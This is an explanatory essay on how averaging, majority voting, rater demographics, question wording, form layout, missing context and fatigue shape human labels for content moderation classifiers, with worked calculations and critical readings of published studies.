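Averaging improves reliability at a predictable rate. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of m ratings:

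m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Raters in the Wikipedia study of personal attacks had an agreement of 0.45. If we treat that as the reliability of a single rating, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 4.5 / 5.05, or 0.89, calculated without using the correct labels.

Unofficial Google Data Science describes a case in which the more reliable raters were the less valid ones. Google had hundreds of ads checked for policy violations by a group of experts and by two groups of generalists, one of which used new labelling tools. The generalists with the old tools agreed with one another even more than the experts did, but they flagged too many ads. Those with the new tools agreed less, yet their combined labels were much closer to the experts'. Had Google gone by agreement alone, it would have kept the old tools. (This treats the experts as the standard, so any error they shared would count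 as valid.)

Sachdeva and Boudol found something similar when nine language models rated comments for hate speech. The models agreed closely on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but they did not use its five answer options as an ordered scale.

### When does a majority vote help?

Suppose nine raters independently judge a harmless post, and the majority decides its label. If each rater has a 30% chance of wrongly flagging the post, the majority label is wrong 9.9% of the time, about a third of a single rater's error rate. If each has a 60% chance, the majority label is wrong 73% of the time, which is worse than using a single rater.

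| Raters | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 98% |

The left-hand column of errors illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies when voters choose between two answers, err independently and are each right with the same probability above one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1, because the share of correct votes settles at each voter's probability of being right. In the other column that share settles at 40%, so the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.

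Methods for learning from several raters often assume conditions favourable to averaging. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues are unusually explicit about this in *When Annotators Disagree*. They assume that all annotators have the same error rates, that each gives the correct label more than half the time whatever that label is, and that annotators' errors are independent given the true label.

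Under such assumptions a vote also carries information about its own quality. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it won by d votes, where p is each voter's chance of being right and q the chance of being wrong:

1 / [1 + (q/p)^d]

For raters of a given accuracy, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin. If raters are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as when only two raters are asked and they agree. If raters are right only 40% of the time on some kind of post, a unanimous vote of five is right with probability 0.12. For these posts, a wider margin makes the label less likely to be right.

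A platform usually knows at most its raters' average accuracy, which can be badly misleading about how often a majority vote will be wrong. If raters are right 90% of the time on 85% of posts, and 25% of the time on the other 15%, which contain something that misleads most people, their average accuracy is about 80%. Putting that figure into the jury theorem gives an error rate of 2% for a majority of nine. The true rate is 14%, because voting almost eliminates errors on the easy posts but makes them more likely on the misleading ones. Adding more raters moves the error rate up toward 15%, the share of posts that are misleading.

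*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As a committee grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that it faces a situation where the typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Voters' errors look independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters, such as misleading evidence, but then most voters will be wrong in some circumstances.

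### How much is another rater worth?

Platforms often have raters work alone so that they don't influence one another, but this doesn't make their errors statistically independent. The raters have all read the same guidelines, perhaps with the same confusing example, and many follow the same news. In the example with the trap, the raters vote separately on each post, yet the correlation between two raters' errors across all posts is 0.34. If one rater got a post wrong, the post is more likely to be one of the traps, so the next rater is more likely to have got it wrong too.

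A short calculation shows what correlation costs. If each rater's error has variance v and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of m errors is:

v × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

With n independent raters it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the m correlated ones are worth:

n = m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the correlation ρ between raters' errors is 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of raters can exceed the limit of 1/ρ, which is 5 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for information sources in general. Arbuzov describes an extreme case in which twelve judges were trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their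 ratings reduces momentary noise to 29% of one judge's, but it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The average therefore looks precise but is almost as biased as a single opinion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the drop from nine to two among language models.

The formula measures how much the average varies, so it misses any constant error that all raters share. A low correlation between raters' errors therefore means that averaging reduces noise well, but it is little evidence about bias. For example, the nine raters who each flag the harmless post with a probability of 60% have uncorrelated errors, so the formula counts them as nine independent raters, but their majority is still wrong 73% of the time.

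### What the classifier inherits

The classifier learns from the errors that averaging leaves in the labels. How much harm they do depends on which items they affect and whether they make the ratings too high or too low.

Take a group of comments that look alike to the classifier, and let p be the share of them that really break the rule. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the share that will carry the label "violating":

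labelled share = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)

Here a is the probability that a violation gets the label "harmless", and b is the probability that a harmless comment gets the label "violating". With enough data, an ideal classifier gives these comments a score equal to the labelled share.

*Symmetric noise* flips both labels equally often. If 10% of labels flip in each direction, a comment that would score p with perfect labels scores 0.1 + 0.8p. The two scores fall on the same side of 0.5, so a platform that acts at 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Any other threshold must be adjusted to give the same decisions. The noisy score can't exceed 0.9, so a platform that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would remove nothing, however obvious the violation.

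*Class-dependent noise* flips one label more often than the other, as a generally severe pool would. If raters call 20% of harmless comments violating and 5% of violating ones harmless, the score is:

0.95p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p

The score reaches 0.5 when p is 0.4, so the classifier now flags some kinds of comment that are usually harmless. But the score still rises with p, so the comments stay in the right order, and a threshold of 0.575 would move the boundary back to p = 0.5. The platform has to know the two error rates to calculate that threshold.

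Majority voting can partly make this correction even when the error rates are unknown. If the raters err independently at these rates, a vote of three cuts the 20% error rate to about 10% and the 5% rate to under 1%, which moves the boundary from 0.4 to about 0.45. With nine raters, the boundary is at 0.49. Soft labels leave it at 0.4 regardless of the number of raters. Majority labels have this advantage as long as the pool of raters is mostly right.

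The closest case to rater bias is *item-dependent noise*, where error rates vary with the content. It is fairly benign if the flips are symmetric for every item and stay below 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that the ideal boundary at 0.5 then stays in place, although any other threshold would need a different correction for each item. Rater bias is rarely symmetric, though. In the table below, most of the pool wrongly flags complaints about Ruritanian landlords, and most of it misses a coded insult:

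| Kind of comment | Rater error on harmless / violating ones | Share that really violates | Ideal score, soft labels | Ideal score, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mostly harmless | 5% / 5% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, mostly violating | 5% / 5% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Landlord complaints | 60% / 5% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Coded insults | 5% / 70% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Voting brings the scores for ordinary comments back to the true shares, but it makes the scores for landlord complaints and coded insults less accurate. The score for landlord complaints rises from 0.64 to 0.76, even though nine in ten are harmless, and the score for coded insults falls close to zero.

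*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that label noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged exactly when, for every item, the most likely recorded label is also the most likely true label. This is Condorcet's requirement applied to each kind of item separately, and the cases in the last two rows of the table don't meet it.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) finds that classifiers tolerate a lot of label noise when it is spread evenly, but that even small amounts can hurt them when concentrated near the decision boundary. A dataset with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate on contentious comments. For example, if 5% of all labels are wrong and all of them fall within the most contentious 8% of comments, then well over half of the labels on those comments are wrong.

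More data of the same kind won't solve the problem either. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that when errors depend on both the item and its true label, the classifier's error has a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. Reducing the error further requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can work with quite unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks random. When the disagreement has a pattern, the classifier learns the pattern along with the real signal. If the test labels come from the same pool, the test won't reveal this, and the results will look better than they should.

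## Do different groups of raters give different labels?

Averaging ratings preserves any overall bias in the pool of raters, and that bias may depend on who is in the pool. The simplest way to test this is to have different groups rate the same comments.

### Three pools, 25,500 comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared how different groups rated 25,500 comments from news sites. They chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and a third for mentioning LGBTQ people. The rest mentioned neither. A contractor recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated every comment as very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) or not toxic (1). "Toxic" meant rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The raters also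 checked for identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

| Type of rating | Control pool's odds relative to LGBTQ pool | Control pool's odds relative to African American pool | Comments with a gap of 1 point or more (LGBTQ / African American pool against control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) | 12.5% / 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.91 | 0.94 | 6.2% / 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 | 8.5% / 8.5% |
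| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.4% / 0.5% |

These average differences are small. If 20% of the LGBTQ pool's ratings were "toxic", an odds ratio of 0.96 would put the control pool at about 19%. The differences also vary in direction. The control pool gave slightly more "insult" labels than the African American pool but fewer "threat" labels. The contractor picked the people who did best on a screening test, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from.

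The last column looks more serious. On about one comment in eight, the control pool's average toxicity rating was at least a point away from the LGBTQ pool's, and the same was true of the African American pool. But averages of five ratings vary a lot by luck. Take a comment that splits every pool evenly between "toxic" (−1) and "not toxic" (1). Two averages will differ by a point or more whenever one set of five has at least three more "toxic" ratings than the other, and the probability of that is:

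2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 11%

If 30% of every pool would say "toxic", the figure is 8%, and if 10% would, it is 1%. Some raters also choose "very toxic", which spreads the ratings out and makes large gaps more common. Luck could easily explain a good part of the 12%, though perhaps not all of it, because most comments in the set were probably less divisive than an even split. Luck would also explain why the gaps ran about equally in both directions and why the two minority pools had almost identical figures.

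Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments with large gaps between pools mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap, and they recommend specialised pools for such comments. But they had selected two thirds of their comments for mentioning an identity, so a random sample of those comments would give a figure close to 71%. The figure for comments with no gap is probably lower because many of those comments were bland. Comments about race and sexuality divide people within every pool, which alone would produce more large gaps between pools. The researchers published all 382,500 ratings, so anyone could check this by shuffling the ratings between pools and counting the large gaps that remain.

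Some individual comments suggest real differences between the groups. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. But both comments were among the hundred with the largest gaps between the groups, and some large gaps occur by chance in a large set. If every rater were equally likely to flag or not flag each of 5,000 comments, there would be about ten comments that all five raters in one group flagged and nobody in the other did.

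The researchers also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, the LGBTQ pool's classifier had the highest AUC (0.79), followed by the control pool's (0.75) and the African American pool's (0.71). On a test set of ordinary news comments, the order was reversed: the African American pool's classifier scored 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. So the choice of pool changed the classifier, but which pool's classifier scored highest depended on who had labelled the test set.

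### Telling a group difference from luck

Real differences on separate comments can cancel across a dataset, so gaps that run in both directions aren't necessarily luck. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore measure the polarisation of each comment, meaning how far its ratings form two separate peaks. They then test whether dividing raters by, say, gender explains the polarisation better than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation. But where comments had only about five ratings each, some polarisation remained however the researchers grouped the raters. They estimate that a reliable analysis takes up to 20 raters per comment, four times as many as Goyal and colleagues had in each pool.

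If one group tends to rate a kind of content as more toxic than another group does, that is better evidence of a group difference than how often the two disagree. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight identity groups. Each post got three ratings from members of the group it mentioned and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed about whether a post was toxic for 27.5% of the posts. That rate isn't surprising with only three ratings a side. If 30% of a single pool of raters would call a post toxic, two random panels of three from that pool will reach different majorities 34% of the time. But outsiders also gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ones to posts about Asians, which is harder to attribute to chance.

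Raters judged whether a post would be toxic *to the group it mentioned*. Members of that group therefore have a stronger claim to be right than in most studies, because other raters had to guess at someone else's reaction. However, a language model wrote the posts, so the results may not apply to posts written by people.

### Dialect

Sometimes one group of raters knows something that another doesn't. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a group of dialects in which some words that sound offensive to outsiders are harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used the words in tweets from two popular datasets to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

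The correlations alone don't prove that raters made mistakes. The first dataset came from searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been an unusual sample. But even judged by the raters' own labels, the classifiers wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in white-aligned English. Of the tweets that raters had labeled inoffensive, a classifier trained on the first dataset called 46% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second dataset's classifier wrongly called 26% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5%. The classifiers had therefore exaggerated whatever bias the labels contained.

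The researchers then tested whether information about dialect would change the ratings. Separate sets of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, with five ratings per tweet in each version. One version showed only the tweet, another added the tweet's likely dialect, and the third asked workers to think about the author's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet could be offensive to anyone and whether it offended them personally.

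For tweets in African American English, the share of workers who said "yes, this could offend someone" fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they thought about race. With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. The average for whether the tweets offended the workers themselves fell significantly only when they thought about race, from 0.33 to 0.25.

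About three quarters of the workers were white, and their ratings changed noticeably when they were given one more fact. This suggests that part of the original gap came from missing information rather than fixed attitudes. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. The experiment had no reference labels, so it can't show how much of the drop was an improvement.

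### Beliefs

Some of the same researchers later asked which raters see offence where. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, five in harmless AAE and five with swearwords. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes. The table shows how strongly these beliefs correlated with each person's average rating of the five posts, where a dash means there was no significant correlation:

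| Rater's beliefs | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Vulgar posts, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The correlations in the first column are large for this kind of research. A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racism scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. The raters' race mattered much less. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Black and white raters did not differ at all on the AAE posts, although the researchers had expected them to.

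Conservative raters judged anti-Black posts more leniently than liberal raters did but judged swearing more harshly, so the difference between the groups depends on the content and is not a general difference in how harshly they rate.

The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and the main effects for anti-Black and AAE posts were in the same direction. Both studies asked for personal opinions and didn't define racism or offensiveness. Raters applying a detailed policy might differ less.

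Raters' beliefs about the group under attack also matter, but perhaps not much. In the study of 857 Americans' stereotypes, published in full as *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues), participants labelled 56 posts on which trained annotators had previously disagreed. They found more hate speech in posts about groups they considered competent. Each extra point on an eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, which implies a difference of only about 23% between the two ends of the scale.

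The trained annotators' majority labels on the full collection of posts showed the opposite relationship, with fewer hate labels for groups associated with competence in English texts. This may be because the trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had stressed harm to marginalised groups. But the real posts may instead have contained more hatred of those groups. The two analyses also measured stereotypes differently, one by asking people and the other from word associations, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

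*Who and What?* (2026) tested many rater characteristics at once to see which ones predicted toxicity ratings in every split of the data. Only two did: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Wanting a post removed is close to judging it toxic, so it does little to explain why raters disagree, and the result is weak evidence that attitudes predict ratings better than demographics do.

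### Political affiliation

Platforms have particular reason to worry about political bias, because users on both sides accuse them of it. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, told crowd workers that they were moderating a real website that had banned political content. The posts came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation campaign, some aimed at liberals, some at conservatives and some posing as news outlets. One group answered the naive question "Is this political?", while the other applied Twitter's official policy. Two experts on the research team set the reference labels.

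The policy raised precision from 0.73 to 0.79, with little change in recall (0.69 and 0.67). Workers' own party made no significant difference to their accuracy. The target of the post did:

| | Posts aimed at liberals | News-style posts | Posts aimed at conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive question | 69% correct | 78% | 83% |
| Twitter's policy | 73% correct | 76% | 84% |

Democratic and Republican raters apparently had similar trouble labeling posts aimed at liberals. A platform that compared its raters by party would have missed that its labels were less accurate for one side's content.

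The researchers then combined the workers into teams of up to three. Majority voting didn't improve precision overall. Flagging a post whenever *any* member flagged it gave a precision of 0.88 with the naive question and 0.91 with the policy. With the policy, this rule also almost closed the gap in correct decisions between posts aimed at liberals (92%) and posts aimed at conservatives (94%). Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct decision. With the policy, teams of Democrats and Republicans reached a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for all-Democrat teams and 0.75 for all-Republican teams.

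These results favour mixed crowds, but they are hard to trust. If one yes is enough to flag a post, a team must catch at least as many political posts as its members do on average, so recall should have gone up. Instead, it fell to 0.41 with the naive question and 0.35 with the policy. Unless the teams' posts were very different from the rest, the rule can't have worked as the paper describes. The participant numbers are also inconsistent. The researchers hired 627 workers and excluded 190 for refusing consent, which leaves at most 437, but they report results for 468. Mixed teams may also have done better partly because they were larger, since two people are more likely than three to share a party.

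Party turns out to be a poor guide to what a rater finds offensive, too. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They calculated agreement among members of each political group, and between members and everyone else:

| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
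|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Republicans agreed with one another slightly less than with other people. Low agreement within every group limits how well demographics can predict an individual rater's answers.

### Insiders disagree with each other

One popular remedy is to have members of a group rate content about that group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this on slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as terms of friendship or pride, where raters from that group should have the greatest advantage. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQ and female raters each judged 100 posts containing a slur aimed at their own community.

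Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was no higher than 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 when raters had to imagine that the author belonged to the community and decide whether a moderation system should report the post. One insider took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The sample is tiny, and the raters had no training, so the exact values mean little. But a platform that recruits three insiders can't assume that their ratings represent the community's view.

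The raters often changed their answers when they imagined an author from outside their community. For posts with the slur against Black people, scores from Google's Perspective API were closer to the raters' answers about outsiders. The scores differed from the share of raters who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when the raters imagined an outsider, compared with 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The classifier has only the text of the post.

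### How the mix of raters sets the label

Suppose Ruritanians use a certain word for one another as a friendly greeting, but most other people think it is a slur. If 80% of outsiders and 10% of Ruritanians would flag it, the expected soft label depends on the share of Ruritanians in the pool:

soft label = 0.8 × (share of outsiders) + 0.1 × (share of Ruritanians)

The average rating is 0.73 if 10% of the pool is Ruritanian and 0.45 if half is. With five raters per comment, the majority label is "violation" 87% of the time in the first pool and 41% in the second.

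Making the pool representative of the population wouldn't necessarily help. Ruritanians would have to make up more than 43% of the raters to bring the soft label below 0.5, and few minorities are anywhere near that large.

Which group is wrong depends on the policy. If the policy forbids only attacks on people for their nationality, most outsiders are wrong because they have misunderstood the greeting. If it bans the word no matter who uses it, most Ruritanians are wrong, however well they understand the greeting. The groups might also agree about what the word means but disagree about how much offence a platform should tolerate, in which case neither has made a factual mistake.

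Even when insiders are right, mixing the groups only partly corrects the label. If the policy allows the greeting, its correct label is 0, but a pool split evenly between insiders and outsiders still gives it 0.45. If outsiders mislabel the greeting because they don't know what the word means, telling every rater its meaning could bring the label much closer to 0 without recruiting anyone.

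## Can the question or the working conditions push all raters the same way?

Recruiting a more varied pool of raters helps with errors that only some groups make. It does little about errors that come from the task, because every rater answers the same question on the same form, often with the same targets to meet. Averaging the ratings doesn't remove these errors, because they shift the pool's average severity or reaction.

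### Asking for a fact or for a ruling

One natural way to ask about the comment on the Ruritanian landlord is "Does this comment say something negative about a nationality?" Another is to show the rater a rule against negative remarks about nationalities and ask whether the comment breaks it. Logically, the two questions should get the same answers.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the question can push raters the same way. They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each rule banned three features. The forum guidelines, for example, banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about race, religion and other sensitive characteristics. For each rule, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably contained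 at least one banned feature.

One group of crowd workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged each item, and the researchers averaged their answers into a soft label.

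The two soft labels for an item differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothes and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The factual questions usually produced more violations, with an average label 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets and less than 8 points higher for clothes and comments.

Some of this gap could come from errors accumulating across features. If raters wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, a harmless item gets at least one wrong tick 14% of the time. But this can't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who could see the rule were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present.

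The evidence for comments is weaker than for the other settings. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 37.8% of meals, and a test at the 5% level could flag that many comments by chance. Chance also explains much of the 10-point average difference, because two sets of 20 raters from the same pool would typically differ by about 10 points on a comment that a fifth of the pool objects to. But chance doesn't explain why the factual labels were higher on average, since chance differences should cancel out over 2,000 comments.

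Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the second group knew more about the setting. They gave a third group the factual questions and told them what the answers were for (for comments, judging whether the text was "respectful"). The gap remained, and the share of comments with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%. They also found, on a subsample, that the labels did not differ significantly when the question asked about complying with the rule instead of breaking it, or when raters judged the features after the violation instead of before.

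The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong ruling could harm somebody, whereas a wrong description usually doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

They also trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the rule-based answers. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding between half and 95% of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model from factual to rule-based labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing it with a larger model trained on factual labels raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. Both figures are rough because results for comments varied considerably between training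 runs.

This comparison treats the rule-based answers as correct, which a platform might dispute. Those answers came from crowd workers who were given a short rule and no training. If a policy team meant to ban all obscene language, then giving a swearing commenter the benefit of the doubt is an error, and the factual labels are closer to the policy. The researchers also chose arguable items, so the gap is probably smaller in an ordinary stream of posts. Still, the two questions measure different things, and a classifier learns to answer whichever one its raters were asked.

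Rating a comment as toxic is different from judging that it broke a policy. Goyal and colleagues asked their raters whether a comment might make people leave a discussion, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks language models much the same question. The question doesn't mention any rule, and a person could sensibly leave a discussion because of a comment that is within the rules. Suppose 55% of a pool of raters would call a comment toxic, but only 45% would say that it violates the policy. A majority vote of nine raters from that pool would label the comment a violation 62% of the time if they were asked about toxicity and 38% of the time if they were asked about the policy, even though the same people answer both questions carefully.

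### What the form asks first

Smaller changes to the form matter too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five layouts of one task. All the workers got the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and the study collected three ratings per tweet for the same 3,000 tweets under each layout.

| Layout | Ratings of "hate speech" | Ratings of "offensive" |
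|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The fourth layout produced a quarter more hate speech ratings than the first, which gave the lowest figures for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that the first layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. They had no reference labels, so they could not determine which layout was most accurate.

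In three of the four comparisons, a question got fewer yes answers when it came second. The paper reports the 1.4-point drop in hate speech ratings between the second and third layouts as clearly significant, but with about 9,000 ratings per layout, the drop is only about two standard errors, even if every rating were independent. The 4.6-point drop in offensive ratings between the last two layouts is more convincing. Raters in the fourth layout had already judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech before rating offensiveness, and the researchers suggest that they may have been tired. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a larger order effect, in which raters called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The effect probably exists, but its size varies too much for a platform to apply a standard correction.

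The layouts affected the classifiers less than they affected the ratings. The classifier trained on the one-screen ratings was the worst at predicting offensiveness ratings from all five layouts combined. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. But classifiers did no better on test ratings from their own layout than on ratings from other layouts. They would have done better on their own layout's ratings if each had learned patterns specific to that layout.

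### What the form leaves out

If a rating form leaves out information that raters need, all of them lack it, like the crowd workers who rated African American English without being told the dialect. Forms most often omit the rest of the conversation. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until the reader learns that someone had just asked for the title of a "hell out" movie.

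Researchers took 10,000 news comments that raters had judged without context and had new raters judge them with the preceding comment on screen. The fraction of raters who saw toxicity fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. Some of these changes must have causes other than the added context, because the original ratings came from ten people per comment and the new ones from five whom the researchers had selected for accuracy.

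In other comparisons, context moved ratings in different directions. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), raters who saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title found more comments toxic than raters who saw neither. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) puts the share of labels that changed in that experiment at 5%, and describes another in which the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% once raters could read the whole thread. Context can reveal that a comment is a joke or that a polite sentence is a taunt. A platform can therefore expect raters without context to tend to make the same mistakes on the same comments, but it can't assume that they will be too harsh.

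*HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that alters hateful text to protect moderators' mental health. Moderators who could reveal the original text caught the largest share of the hate speech, although the comparison is only descriptive.

### When violations are rare

The items a rater has just seen can also influence the next rating. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found such effects in three crowdsourced datasets. After giving a label, a rater may be more likely to repeat it or to avoid it. Averaging removes most of this effect if each rater gets the items in a different random order, but not if everyone works through a batch in the same order, because the errors then fall on the same items.

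Random ordering doesn't help if nearly everything in the stream is harmless. Airport screeners and radiologists who rarely see a target tend to miss more of the targets that do appear, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how majority voting affects it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the majority of seven students missed even more, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for raters who are wrong more often than right.

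The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a commercial app for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in test images with known answers, which it used to give users feedback and award prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the test images for some users and 50% for others. With the 20% mix, labels based on nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and neural networks trained on those labels missed 24%. The 50% mix reduced misses and increased false alarms, both in the labels and in the networks. The mix of test images, a quality-control setting that users had no reason to notice, had thus shifted everyone's judgement.

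Many moderation teams also mix known items into the work, and these are often rare too, as they were in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues. But moderators may not miss violations for the same reason as people looking at blood cells. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes research that found the opposite effect, with people becoming more willing to call something a target as targets became rarer. Whether raters get feedback on each answer can determine which effect appears. Moderators who get little feedback might therefore become stricter as violations become rarer, flagging comments they would have ignored in a worse batch.

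### Tiredness, repetition and time pressure

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

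The students sped up early, when agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off, so working faster doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Agreement was closely related to timing. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers think that exams and deadlines spread the later work over more days. Agreement of 0.98 is so high that the students may have been sitting together and comparing answers, although they were supposed to work independently.

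This is decent evidence that raters drift, but not that they drift in the same direction, which would have kept agreement high. Shared drift is the more worrying possibility in moderation, where most items are harmless and a tired rater's easiest answer is "no violation".

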